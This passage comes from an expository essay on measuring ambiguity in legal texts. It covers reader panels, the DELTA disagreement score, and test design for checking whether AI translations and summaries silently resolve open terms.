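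The models did badly. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write out the different readings, human judges found its answers correct in 32% of cases, compared with about 90% for the linguists' answers. GPT-4 also gave contradictory answers for 76% of the pairs of readings, marking as true that the sentence could mean either one, that it could *only* mean the first, and that it could *only* mean the second. Of the smaller models the researchers trained to give several labels, the best found exactly the right set for 43.6% of the sentence pairs, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

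Liu and colleagues also tried a method that could work for translations and summaries. A paraphrase of an ambiguous sentence either keeps the ambiguity or picks a reading. So if a model gives two labels when it compares a sentence with its paraphrase, the sentence is probably ambiguous and the paraphrase may have settled it. They tested this on 200 fact-checked political claims. The method flagged 88.8% of the claims that fact-checkers had criticized as ambiguous, but only about one in eight flagged claims had drawn that criticism. Some of the others were ambiguous in ways the fact-checkers had not mentioned. A lawyer could review many false alarms in a two-page resolution, but probably not in a tax code.

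### Newer tests of ambiguity recognition

GPT-4 is now old, but later tests have not shown that the problem is gone. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity*, collected 900 ambiguous Chinese sentences and wrote unambiguous versions of them. They then asked eight language models whether each sentence was ambiguous. The best, DeepSeek-R1, scored 62.6 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to ambiguous and clear sentences. Its score rose to 87.0 when the prompt included similar examples with answers. The reasoning models often called clear sentences ambiguous, so a checker built on one might give a reviewer too many false warnings.

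A much smaller model that the researchers trained on part of the dataset scored 91.8, so the task is learnable, at least within one dataset. But the score may partly reflect differences in style between the rewritten sentences and the originals, so such a model may not work on statutes.

Listing the meanings was harder still. DeepSeek-R1 found 39.7% of the meanings the annotators had recorded, and telling it that the sentence was ambiguous raised this only to 40.3%. None of the eight models produced a complete and exact list for a single sentence. The scoring relied on another model, which may partly explain such an extreme result. But warning a model that a text is ambiguous evidently does not make it good at finding the meanings.

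In 2026, Mo and colleagues made the task easier by showing twelve models an ambiguous sentence beside a similar clear one and asking which was more ambiguous. On their own dataset, the models were right 51% to 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In one pair, Qwen3-32B chose the clear sentence, explaining that "scientific evidence" is an abstract concept that people may interpret differently. This was wrong for the test, which was about grammar, but the model had noticed something like vagueness, which would often be more useful to find in a statute. A test that counts only ambiguity could therefore underrate a model's ability to check legal texts.

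The most encouraging results come from business tasks. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) planted three ambiguities in each task and asked GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to identify their types. All four scored above 0.93 out of 1 at finding conflicting facts and imprecise definitions. They differed most on imprecise language, where DeepSeek struggled and GPT-5.1 missed cases because it was cautious about reporting them. The models were given a list of types with examples and told that each task contained exactly three ambiguities. A model checking the summary of a statute has no such help unless a lawyer marks the open terms first.

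## Measuring openness by how far readers disagree

An entailment check accepts "No cars may enter" as a summary of "No vehicles may enter", but it doesn't test what readers would conclude about a motorcycle. A more direct method is to show readers a text, describe particular cases, and ask what the text allows in each. If everyone gives the same answer about motorcycles, the text settles the point for those readers. If half would let the motorcycle in and half wouldn't, the text is probably open on motorcycles, even if it sounds precise.

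Such a group is called a *reader panel*, and its members can be people or language models that simulate people. A split in the panel is evidence of openness but not proof, since readers may also disagree out of carelessness or dislike of the rule. Disagreement alone does not establish ambiguity, a point made in the headline of Garner's column. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on what the researchers ask and whom they ask.

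### Two senses of "ambiguous"

A judge who calls a statute ambiguous may be unsure what it means, or may think that readers would disagree about it even if each felt certain. In 2010 Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani tested whether this distinction matters by surveying nearly 1,000 law students. Litigation and Trial's *Univ of Chicago Professors and Judges Debate Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010) describes the survey and the argument that followed.

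One question concerned a US law that set a minimum sentence of five years for distributing more than one gram of a "mixture or substance" containing LSD. The defendant had sold 50 milligrams of LSD on blotter paper, which brought the total weight to five grams. The students had to consider whether the paper counted toward the weight.

When the researchers asked students whether a statute was ambiguous as applied to the facts, the answers depended strongly on which policy outcome the students preferred. This bias did not appear when the question was whether ordinary readers of English would agree on the meaning. The researchers suggest that the first question makes people consult how sure they feel, which they easily confuse with what they want, while the second makes them think about other people.

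Two of the survey's critics raised points that apply to any reader panel. The law professor William Eskridge objected that the survey repeatedly asked which reading was "better", which invites people to say what the law should be. Judge Frank Easterbrook was surprised that so many first-year students found the LSD law clear, when every judge who heard the real case on appeal had found it ambiguous. He also pointed out that judges read a clause in context. Unlike the students, they knew that the same statute distinguished between pure and diluted PCP but counted the whole mixture for every other drug.

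Easterbrook's surprise is a good reason to ask readers to decide cases. A student who is sure that the paper counts and another who is sure that it doesn't will both call the statute clear, but they will give different answers about the defendant. A panel should therefore apply the text instead of rating its clarity, and should see enough of the surrounding law to do so properly.

Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2011), in *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*, followed this up with more than 1,500 law students. In one case, a drug dealer had offered a gun in exchange for cocaine, and the statute added prison time for anyone who "uses" a firearm in relation to a drug offence. The students first said which outcome they preferred as policy, then tried to set that preference aside and interpret the text. They found this very hard, and their preferences affected their answers about both the text's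 ordinary meaning and what the drafters wanted. Asking how ordinary readers would understand the statute reduced the effect. But when the students predicted what a court would do, they still tended to predict the result they wanted.

Telling a panel to be neutral will therefore not make it neutral, but this is less damaging than it sounds. Someone who favours long prison sentences and someone who opposes them can both see that 30 hours is more than 24, so preferences mostly affect the answer where the wording leaves room for them. If the same mix of people reads two versions of a law, their preferences are present in both sets of answers.

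### A panel of models

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) used language models as the readers in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, a version of which appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2026. Their texts were 56 rules for AI systems, not statutes. They adapted the rules from the principles Anthropic had published for its model Claude, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five openly available models read real conversations between people and a chatbot, and judged whether the chatbot's response complied with each rule. The researchers then calculated the entropy of the verdicts on each conversation. The formula is the same as for semantic entropy, but it uses the shares of the panel's verdicts, so it measures how differently readers apply one text rather than how much a model's translations vary.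 With two possible verdicts and logarithms to base 2, a unanimous panel scores 0, a four-to-one split 0.72 and a three-to-two split 0.97.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those rules this happened in more than 85%. One of the two requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to apply to a soup recipe. These figures probably overstate how ambiguous the rules are, because a single differing answer among the five models counts as disagreement. If each model made random mistakes in a tenth of perfectly clear cases, they would still disagree in 41% of them.

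The researchers told the models to read each rule narrowly, then broadly, and picked out the conversations where this reversed the verdict. In those conversations, the verdicts that all five models gave without any instruction matched the broad reading more often than the narrow one, though for a few rules the narrow reading was more common.

He and colleagues then rewrote five of the most disputed rules to reduce disagreement, and scored the old and new wording on the same 5,000 conversations. Here the readers were one model given 12 different instructions, based on the principles judges use to interpret statutes. For the rule about threats to humanity, the average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033. The researchers selected revisions that most of seven human reviewers thought had not substantially changed the meaning.

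One of those versions shows why a lower entropy score can be misleading. The original rule said that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the revised one said that it must not "promote or condone" them. (The paper's discussion swaps the two, but its list of rules shows which came first.) Entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027, but much of the agreement may have come from irrelevant conversations. A soup recipe, for example, plainly satisfies the revised rule but arguably breaks the original, since it does nothing to oppose torture. The revision made the rule clearer by removing the duty to oppose these practices, and entropy doesn't measure that loss.

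### The DELTA score

The most fully developed measure of this kind is DELTA (Divergence Evaluation of Linguistic Text Ambiguity), which Dong and colleagues published in 2026. It is meant for any text that tells people what they may or must do, and it works as follows:

1. Choose the texts to compare.
2. Collect cases, which are short descriptions of realistic events on which people might disagree.
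3. Assemble readers with a wide range of interests and views.
4. For every text and case, ask each reader whether the text permits what happened and, separately, whether it prohibits it.
5. Calculate how far the readers disagree on each case, then average over the cases.

Step 4 asks two questions because a text can fail to address a case at all. Dong and colleagues give the example of a school rule that students cannot use AI for their homework. A student uses AI to quiz herself on the course. The rule does not prohibit this, but a reader may hesitate to say that the rule permits it. A reader who answers "permitted" and "not prohibited" counts as 1, and one who gives the opposite answers counts as 0. A reader who answers yes to both questions, or no to both, counts as 0.5.

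If *x* is the average of these values over all readers, the *disagreement score* for the case is:

> *d* = 4*x*(1 − *x*)

The score is 0 if all readers agree, 0.84 if the average verdict *x* is 0.7, and 1 if it is 0.5. The chance that two verdicts drawn at random would conflict is 2*x*(1 − *x*), which can never exceed one half, so the formula doubles it to give a scale from 0 to 1. The score for the whole text is the mean over all cases.

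The score also divides exactly into two parts:

> *d* = (4/*n*) Σ *xₖ*(1 − *xₖ*) + 4*s*²

Here *n* is the number of readers, *xₖ* is the value for reader *k*, and *s*² is the variance of the readers' values. The first part measures the indecision of individual readers, and the second measures disagreement between them. Since each reader's value can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, the first part is simply the share of readers at 0.5. Three imaginary panels of ten show the difference:

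| Panel | Average | Indecision | Disagreement between readers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five say permitted, five say prohibited | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All ten are undecided | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Four say permitted, four are undecided, two say prohibited | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.96 |

Readers on the first panel understand their text in opposite ways, while the second panel's text may be about something else. One of the policies in the study reads, in full, "The university affirms its commitment to truth." It has no obvious bearing on a professor who hung a police-support flag on his office door, so it could score close to 1 on that case without anyone disputing its meaning. Silence is also a kind of openness, but anyone who uses the score on summaries should report the two parts separately, because a summary can become silent by leaving something out.

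Recruiting people for every text is expensive, so Dong and colleagues also built a simulated version, LLM-DELTA. They showed GPT-5 two texts at a time and asked for scenarios that comply with the first but violate the second, so the scenarios tend to focus on points where the texts differ. GPT-5 also invented 30 readers, in pairs with opposing interests, and wrote a short biography for each. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then answered the two questions in the role of each reader.

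The researchers chose a model that answers without reasoning first, partly because it was cheap and partly because reasoning tends to make the simulated readers agree. But if the amount of disagreement depends on which model simulates the readers, the score measures the model as well as the text. The model also answered each question only once, with some randomness, so a chance mismatch between a reader's two answers would count as indecision.

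### How well simulated readers match people

To test the simulation, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university policies on speech, ranging from platitudes to a close copy of the American legal test for incitement. The 20 cases came from real campus controversies. US adults recruited online each judged all 20 cases under two of the policies. Thirty people read each policy, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents. The researchers told them to apply the policy as written, like a referee, and to set aside their own views.

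The simulated panel's ranking of the policies had a correlation of 0.48 with the human panel's (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), which Dong and colleagues call moderate. Two rankings with that correlation usually agree on about two out of every three pairs, while guessing would get one in two right. The policies were also very different from one another by design. A statute and its translation are usually much more alike, so simulated readers may be even less reliable at telling which is more open.

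Simpler alternatives to DELTA did worse. A score based on how concrete a policy's words are had almost no relation to the human results. Dong and colleagues also had three large models rate each policy's ambiguity directly, from 1 to 7, but the average rating was only weakly related to the human results. A longer prompt that described the idea behind DELTA and told the models to imagine cases and a range of people did not fix the direct ratings.

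Direct ratings failed completely on a set of texts that Dong and colleagues designed to be misleading. They modelled the test on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic and used 20 texts, 32 cases and 30 simulated readers. Half the texts sounded vague, but readers with opposing views would apply them in the same way. The other half sounded exact but depended on a term that the two sides understood differently. In an example from elsewhere in the study, a requirement that new commercial buildings have "net-zero" carbon emissions as soon as they are finished reads like a precise regulation, yet a developer and an environmentalist may disagree about whether buying carbon offsets counts.

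LLM-DELTA ranked the ten vague-sounding texts as the least ambiguous, as intended, while the direct ratings produced nearly the reverse order. The result is stronger evidence against direct ratings than for LLM-DELTA, because the researchers designed the readers to disagree about the terms in question. They acknowledge that someone could construct a set that misleads LLM-DELTA too. But the failure of direct ratings still matters for anyone who plans to ask a model "How ambiguous is this clause?"

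Direct ratings can work with more guidance. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal of prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events and sometimes dispute what the wording covers. Models scored the contracts for clarity using a detailed checklist. Given one contract that later led to a dispute and one that didn't, the scores would rate the disputed one as less clear about three times in four. The checklist was specific to such contracts, and court cases would need their own. Still, the study tested its scores against actual disputes, which nobody has yet done for DELTA, according to its creators' list of future work.

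### Openness and public support

Dong and colleagues also used the score to test whether ambiguous statements attract support from opposing sides. As noted in the discussion of constructive ambiguity, they found no evidence of this. They studied four online discussions, one about regulating Uber in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. The discussion software had sorted the participants in each into two groups that tended to vote differently. For each statement, the researchers used the agreement rate from the group that liked it less, so a high figure required support from both groups.

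The four discussions did not show that ambiguity helps people compromise. More ambiguous statements did not consistently do better in any of them, and did somewhat worse in the one about energy. A British experiment, in which an AI system drafted statements for small groups that began with opposing views, had similar results. Fewer people agreed strongly with the more ambiguous drafts, and more agreed only slightly or were neutral, while the share who disagreed hardly changed.

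Dong and colleagues note that this is a correlation in public discussions, and that ambiguity may still help elites bargain, an exception that covers most treaties.

Translation may also have affected the scores. The participants wrote in Chinese and German, and GPT-5 translated every statement into English before the scoring. The prompt told it to preserve hedging and policy terms, but the researchers did not score the originals. If GPT-5 resolved some of the ambiguous wording, as translation models often do, then some statements that were ambiguous to the people voting on them looked clear in the analysis. Dong and colleagues mention such translation effects among the factors they did not account for.

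### Comparing a source with its translation or summary

The same measure could show how much openness a translation or summary has removed. One panel would judge a set of cases under the source text, another would judge the same cases under the translation or summary, and the difference between their scores would measure the openness lost. Dong and colleagues did not use DELTA this way, although the Chinese and German statements would have suited it. A study by He and colleagues came closer by scoring each rule before and after revision, but the revisions were meant to remove openness.

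The clause requires an operator to notify the authority of a serious incident "without undue delay", and the summary replaces this with "within 24 hours". In each of four cases, the staff were busy making a damaged plant safe, but the notice arrived after a different length of time. The figures, which are invented, show the share of readers who say the text permits the delay. For simplicity, no reader is undecided.

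| Notice arrives after | "Without undue delay" | "Within 24 hours" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 days | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 30 hours | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 hours | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

For the source, the four disagreement scores are 1, 0.84, 0.36 and 0, with a mean of 0.55. For the summary, they are 0, 0, 0.36 and 0, with a mean of 0.09, so most of the openness has gone. The remaining 0.36 comes from the one reader in ten who apparently thinks that saving the plant excuses a late report even under a fixed deadline. The table also shows that nearly every reader of the source thinks an operator who reported after 30 hours complied with the law, while nearly every reader of the summary thinks the operator broke it.

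The score can miss a change in strictness, because 4*x*(1 − *x*) is the same for a share of 0.3 as for a share of 0.7. Suppose another summary says "as soon as possible", and the shares are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. The individual scores are 0.36, 0.84, 1 and 0, so the mean is again 0.55. The summary is as vague as the source by this measure, but it is stricter, because three of the four shares have fallen by 0.4. Readers are now evenly split over a 30-hour delay that nearly everyone accepted under the source's wording.

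An evaluation must therefore also report the average size of the change in the shares, whether up or down. This is 0.5 for the 24-hour summary and 0.3 for "as soon as possible". In the park example, only this measure shows the change for motorcycles. Everyone who reads "No vehicles may enter" says a motorcycle is prohibited, and nearly everyone who reads "No cars may enter" says it is permitted. Both texts score about 0 for disagreement on that case, but the share who say it is permitted rises from 0 to almost 1.

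A change in the shares does not always mean that the output has resolved an ambiguity. The summary "Operators have duties to report incidents" doesn't mention timing, so most readers would be undecided about all four delays. The share for a two-hour delay would fall from 1.0 towards 0.5, and the disagreement score would rise. This is a milder fault than false precision, because undecided readers know that they have to look further.

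All these figures depend on which cases the panel judges. If it also judged a notice after five minutes and one after two years, everybody would accept the first and reject the second under both texts. The source's score would fall from 0.55 to 0.37, the summary's from 0.09 to 0.06, and the average change from 0.5 to 0.33. Dong and colleagues stress that scores have meaning only within one set of cases and readers, so scores of 0.4 for one statute and 0.6 for another, from separate studies, don't show which is more open. Applying GPT-5's method to the source and the output would find the revealing cases quickly, but it would also exaggerate the loss, because the method searches only for cases on which the two texts differ.

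Using a separate panel for each text is safer, because people who have judged the cases under one text may try to be consistent when judging them under the other. But separate panels also differ by chance. Two panels of 30 people who read the same text would differ by about 0.1, on average, in a case that divides readers evenly, so a change of that size in one case is no evidence of a faulty translation.

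### Readers in two languages

Comparing an English clause with an English summary requires only one kind of reader. A translation normally has different readers from its source, and they may differ in more than language. French readers of *sans retard injustifié* might be stricter about delays than English readers of "without undue delay" because they are used to stricter authorities. The shares of readers giving each answer would then differ even if the translation were perfect.

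Bilingual readers avoid part of this problem. If they are randomly assigned to read one version or the other, the two panels should have similar attitudes. However, people fluent in both languages may read a translation with the other language in mind, and some language pairs have few such readers. The alternative is to use separate French and English panels and include some clauses that are equally exact in both languages, such as a deadline of 24 hours, because any difference between the panels on those clauses comes from the readers.

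The cases also need to be translated, which can introduce the difference the test is meant to measure, for example if a case says "incident" in English and *accident* in French. Cases built from times, amounts and physical events are safer than ones that repeat the wording of the law.

### Lawyers and other readers

Lawyers and laypeople can find different terms open. A layperson who reads that states "ought" to obey an order of the International Court of Justice may well think the states have a choice, while a lawyer knows that the court decided otherwise in *LaGrand*. A lawyer who reads "liable" and "responsible" in the same act will look for a difference that other readers may not notice. Legal training can therefore raise or lower a text's openness score.

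Large studies with both kinds of reader are possible. In *Statutory Interpretation From the Outside*, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2022) had 4,500 people in the United States and a sample of law students judge hypothetical cases, to find out whether ordinary readers follow the linguistic rules of thumb that judges apply to statutes. The study had a different purpose, but its task was close to what a reader panel would do.

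It is better for lawyers and laypeople to judge both the statute and the summary, in separate panels. If lawyers judged only the statute and laypeople only the summary, as the usual readers of each, the change in disagreement would combine the effect of the summary with the effect of legal training. The lawyers' answers show whether the summary has changed the law as a court might see it, and the laypeople's answers show what the public will believe the law says.

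Lawyers are not necessarily more neutral. The students in Farnsworth's surveys were at the start of their training, but judges are also suspected of letting their preferences affect how they read the law. Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, calls it a longstanding question whether judges who cite dictionaries and linguistic rules are sincerely looking for ordinary meaning or justifying an outcome they prefer. Lawyers can also disagree because they hold different theories of interpretation. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, *Does judicial disagreement imply ambiguity?*, suggests that a judge should give weight to other judges' votes only if those judges share relevant parts of the same approach. If a judge who follows the wording closely disagrees with one who looks mainly to the law's purpose, the cause may be their different theories rather than ambiguity in the text.

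He and colleagues count such disagreement as ambiguity, and deliberately gave their simulated readers different theories. That seems the right choice for measuring loss in translation, because courts do follow different approaches, and a phrase that judges could read differently is open for anyone who has to predict the result. Lawyers who all belonged to one school might find the phrase clear and miss the openness a translator had removed.

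### Simulated readers with the translator's habits

Simulated readers can be used on every clause of a treaty, but they are least reliable where the translation went wrong. Suppose a model tends to take "without undue delay" to mean about a day, and so writes "within 24 hours". If the same model then plays the readers of the source, few of them will accept a delay of 30 hours. Their shares for the four cases might be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0, giving the source a score of 0.25. The summary's score is still 0.09, but the average change is 0.05 instead of 0.5, so the measured loss almost disappears even though the summary is the same.

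Inventing 30 biographies may not solve this. A simulated plant manager and a simulated environmentalist may have opposite interests but interpret "undue" the same way because one model simulates both. Using another company's model should help, but perhaps not much, since the five models in He and colleagues' panel came from three developers and all leaned towards broad readings.

Dong and colleagues warn that simulated readers may misrepresent real people, particularly in languages other than English, and that officials might use them to pretend they had consulted people. A large drop in a simulated score after translation is therefore worth a lawyer's attention, but a small drop should not reassure anyone until people have judged at least some of the same cases.

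## How to build a test and compare remedies

Someone has to choose which clauses to test before a reader panel can measure how much openness a translation or summary has lost. If testers pick terms that look ambiguous to them, a model's score partly reflects how well its output matches their judgment. In *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements*, Massey, Rutledge and colleagues (2014) gave 17 people on a graduate privacy course 104 lines of a US regulation on electronic health records and a list of six kinds of ambiguity to look for. In 50 minutes, they found an average of 33 ambiguities each, about one every three lines. They did not agree strongly on the number or kinds of ambiguity.

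### Terms that are open on independent evidence

Drafting records are the best evidence that an ambiguity was deliberate, as when members of the US Congress "agreed to disagree" about retroactivity in 1991. Such records are rare, so most test items will have to come from other sources.

Litigation is a much larger source of test items. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 questions from US federal appeals in which one of the three judges dissented. They estimate that about 13,000 decisions since 1950 meet their criteria. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to England and Wales and to Ireland. It assumes that a dissent shows competent experts reaching different answers. That assumption is reasonable, but judges can also disagree about the facts or about theories of interpretation.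 A tester should read both opinions and keep only the cases where the two sides give different meanings to the same words. Each item also needs a date, because the majority's ruling may have settled the term's meaning for later readers.

Questions that a court expressly reserved, like the three in *Carpenter*, require the least judgement from the tester, because the court itself said it was not deciding them. They are better suited to testing summaries of judgments than translations of statutes. Authentic versions that diverge can supply translation items, because the legal presumption that they agree offers what Martino, in *Determining Indeterminacy*, calls a "mere veneer of certainty". The tester still has to rule out divergences that are plain mistakes.

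Each item should also have a written rule stating which readings the translation or summary must preserve. The translation benchmark by Zouhar and colleagues has one such item, though it isn't from a legal text. It is a Latin oracle to a soldier that promises either a safe return or death in war, depending on where the reader pauses. The rule requires the German translation to leave both readings possible. Most models put a comma before "never", so their translations promised a safe return, while the human translator left out the punctuation.

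Specific rules also make automatic scoring more trustworthy. When a model checked translations against each item's rules, its ranking of the translation systems correlated at about 0.91 with the ranking by human raters. The correlation was only 0.35 for models that judged quality in general.

### Clear clauses as controls

A test with only open terms would reward a model that attaches "lawyers may disagree" to every sentence. Each open clause therefore needs a *control*, a similar clause that has one clear meaning on the point tested:

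> The operator shall notify the authority of a serious incident within 72 hours of its occurrence.

"Serious" is still vague here, but a report after 100 hours is clearly late. Similar wording makes it harder for a model to guess from style, as in the sentence pairs by Mo and colleagues. Some controls should also look open to interpretation but have a settled meaning, like "coke ovens" in the environmental directive.

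Suppose a test has 100 such pairs, each with an open clause and a control. A model that hedges everything gets all the open clauses right and all the controls wrong, while one that never hedges does the reverse. Both models score 50% if the tester averages over clauses, but zero if a pair counts only when the model handles both clauses correctly.

Two papers on related tasks suggest that this precaution is necessary. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tested models on medical cases with missing information, some of which could still be decided. The models and prompts that produced fewer premature judgements also produced more refusals to decide cases that the facts settled. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a labelling scheme for legal answers under which "Constitutional law is controversial, so I cannot summarize it" fails, because current law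 supplies an answer.

Models also often make the opposite mistake and settle questions they should leave open. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which models answered after silently assuming facts the user had left out 41.1% of the time. It also cites AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that a model should decline to answer, on which extra training in reasoning made models worse at declining by 24% on average. Such training might therefore make a model more likely to resolve a statute's ambiguity, though neither result comes from translating or summarizing law.

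### Texts the model already knows

Resolution 242 is a poor test item by itself, because models have read decades of commentary on its missing article. A model that writes *de territoires*, or adds a note about the dispute, may be remembering the controversy. It might still close the same construction in a fisheries treaty that nobody has written about. (The Latin oracle is famous as well, and most models failed it, so fame does not guarantee a good result.)

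Blair-Stanek and Van Durme changed the names of people and organizations because the models had almost certainly seen the cases in training. Changing names is not enough when the phrase itself is famous. A tester could move the construction to a new setting, such as "withdrawal of company vehicles from depots occupied during the strike", and give the model both versions. If the model preserves the ambiguity more often in the original, memory probably explains part of the difference. The Security Council's records are not evidence that the new phrase is ambiguous, so a panel of readers would have to confirm that it is, through a high disagreement score. Using less familiar sources avoids some of this work. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* notes that models seem to know US law better than that of other English-speaking countries, which is a reason to include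 Irish cases. Texts newer than the model's training data are better still.

Testers should be wary of letting a model write the items. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had OpenAI's o1 condense each case into five paragraphs, with the arguments for both sides at equal strength. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 then agreed with each other 79% of the time, but GPT-4o agreed with the real court only 54% of the time and Claude 3.5 only 53%. One explanation the researchers offer is that condensing the cases tilted some questions towards one side. That mattered little for their main question, whether a model repeats its own answer. But in a test of whether models silently resolve ambiguity, the source text itself would already favour one reading.

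### Expert annotators and a human baseline

Lawyers often disagree about how law applies. For *AGB-DE* (2024), a collection of clauses from German consumer contracts, two experts initially agreed on 76% of their legal assessments. Many of the disagreements were about vague legal terms, for instance whether a payment deadline was unreasonably long. The researchers then added agreed interpretations of these terms to the guidelines. This was sensible for producing consistent labels, but it would remove the ambiguity that a test of openness is meant to study.

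In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two annotators trained in French civil law judged whether court decisions had applied particular articles without citing them. They agreed on 66.6% of items (kappa 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement). The study treats the 339 items they disagreed on as possible examples of what Hart called the penumbra, the borderline cases around a legal concept's clear core.

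In a test of open terms, expert disagreement over whether a 30-hour delay is "undue" is evidence about the clause, but if experts disagree over whether a summary has settled that question, the labels are unreliable and the instructions need revision. Annotators will probably agree more on the labels if they see the list of readings and the surrounding law. The law students recruited by Beauchemin and colleagues had neither, which may partly explain why they agreed so poorly.

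Human translators and summarizers should work on the same clauses as the model, because people also resolve ambiguous terms and a model's failure rate means little without theirs. They should get the same context and instructions as the model, without being told what the test measures, and more than one person should work on each item. *Towards English* (2026), a study of English-to-Mizo legal translation, compared a system's output with one translator's choices. The most common terminology error was leaving an English term untranslated, which happened in 21.7% of the segments chosen for their legal terms. This was probably a fault in most cases, but the same comparison would also count it as an error if a system kept the original word on purpose.

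The annotators, unlike the translators, should know what to look for. When raters in the study by Zouhar and colleagues judged translations without seeing the rules, they scored the human versions 81.4 out of 100 and those of the best model 77.0. With the rules, the scores were 90.8 and 68.1. Without the rules, the raters had evidently missed, or given little weight to, many of the failures the items were meant to expose. The comparison somewhat favors the human translations because the people who wrote them also wrote the rules.

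### Four outcomes

Annotators can then give each output one of four labels:

| Outcome | Example for "without undue delay" |
|---|---|
| Kept | "Operators must report serious incidents without undue delay." |
| Settled and flagged | "Report within 24 hours. This is a cautious reading, as the law gives no figure." |
| Settled silently | "Operators must report serious incidents within 24 hours." |
| Openness added | "Operators should report serious incidents in good time." |

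The annotator lists the readings, or the answers to borderline cases, that the source allows, then checks which ones the output still allows. If the output allows the same ones, the annotator marks the term "kept." If any are missing, the annotator checks whether the output includes a warning. If the output allows answers that the source rules out, it has added openness. On a control clause, only "kept" is correct, and a needless warning counts as added openness.

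A warning counts only if it identifies the term and states that the source leaves it open. "Consult a lawyer" does neither. Existing rubrics are a partial guide. Under the one in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), a single answer with no disclaimer of ambiguity does not count as abstaining. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) separates attempts to answer from refusals, and counts an answer that calls the context "limited" but then gives a likely "no" as an attempt. Here, that answer should count as silent about the ambiguity, because its caveat is about missing information. A reader would assume that more information would settle the question, when the law itself may leave it open.

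Some outputs fit more than one label. *Écoles et hôpitaux publics* makes it clear that the hospitals are public but unclear whether the schools are, so annotators should label each question separately. If a summary omits the clause and readers would infer an answer from the omission, annotators should label it a silent resolution. Otherwise, they should count it separately as a point not covered.

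Whether "settled and flagged" counts as a pass depends on the document. It passes in a summary for plant operators, but only "kept" passes in an authentic version of a treaty.

### What an alarm is worth

Labelling by hand is feasible for a test but not for everything an institution translates, so in practice an automatic detector would have to decide which clauses a person reads. Suppose a model has translated 1,000 clauses and silently settled 50 of them. A detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

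| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silently settled | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not silently settled | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms (about 30%) are correct, although the detector seems fairly accurate. False alarms outnumber true ones because sound clauses are nineteen times as common as flawed ones.

The detector is still useful. A reviewer who reads only the flagged clauses reads 135 instead of 1,000 and finds a real problem in about three of every ten, compared with one in twenty without the detector. But software should not automatically rewrite every flagged clause, because that would change 95 sound translations to repair 40. Reviewers may also start to dismiss alarms too quickly when about seven in ten are false.

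The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common the fault is. With the same detector and only 10 silently settled clauses, there would be 8 true alarms and 99 false ones, so about 7% of alarms would be correct. With 200 such clauses, 67% would be. An institution therefore can't apply the share from a test set, where half the clauses may be open, to its ordinary work.

The rate of false alarms also varies between detectors. In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), two models checked the same English translations of legal questions from Bangladesh, some of which contained planted errors. One model flagged 14.1% of the items without planted errors, and the other flagged 1.7%. If the detector in the example above had those false-alarm rates and still caught 80% of faults, 23% of its alarms would be right at the higher rate and 71% at the lower. The comparison is rough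 because a checker that seldom raises an alarm may miss more faults, and some flagged items may have contained mistakes that nobody had planted.

A second detector could check the 135 flagged clauses. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 32 true alarms and 9 or 10 false ones would remain, so 77% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But the two detectors together would miss 18 of the 50 faults, compared with 10 for the first alone. Similar models would also make many of the same mistakes, so the second check would be less useful.

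Somebody also needs to read some of the unflagged clauses so that the institution can learn what it is missing. This takes a lot of reading, because the 865 unflagged clauses contain only 10 faults. A random sample of 100 would include about one on average, and about three times in ten it would include none. For a short treaty or a Security Council resolution, it is simpler for a person to check every clause.

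### Quoting the term and adding notes

No published study seems to have compared remedies for silent resolution on legal texts, so the evidence for each comes from other tasks. The natural way to compare them would be to run every remedy on the same pairs of clauses and record the four outcomes, the added length and what lay readers conclude.

The simplest remedy is to print the original term beside its rendering, as in "promptly ('without undue delay')", which adds only a few words. It doesn't stop a model from choosing too narrow a rendering, but it gives the reader something to question or show to a lawyer. The quotation has to include enough of the original to show the ambiguity. For Resolution 242, that means quoting "from territories occupied" rather than just "territories", so that the reader can see the missing article. It is not known how often readers notice such details.

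A translator's note can state the possible readings explicitly, which helps people who don't know the source language. Models are seldom good at finding the terms that need a note without help, so notes are likely to work best where a lawyer has marked the terms first. Notes can also make the text much longer. The average participant found 33 ambiguities in the 104 lines of the health-records regulation. A 20-word note on each would add about 660 words, and most readers would skip the notes.

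### Glossaries and alternative readings

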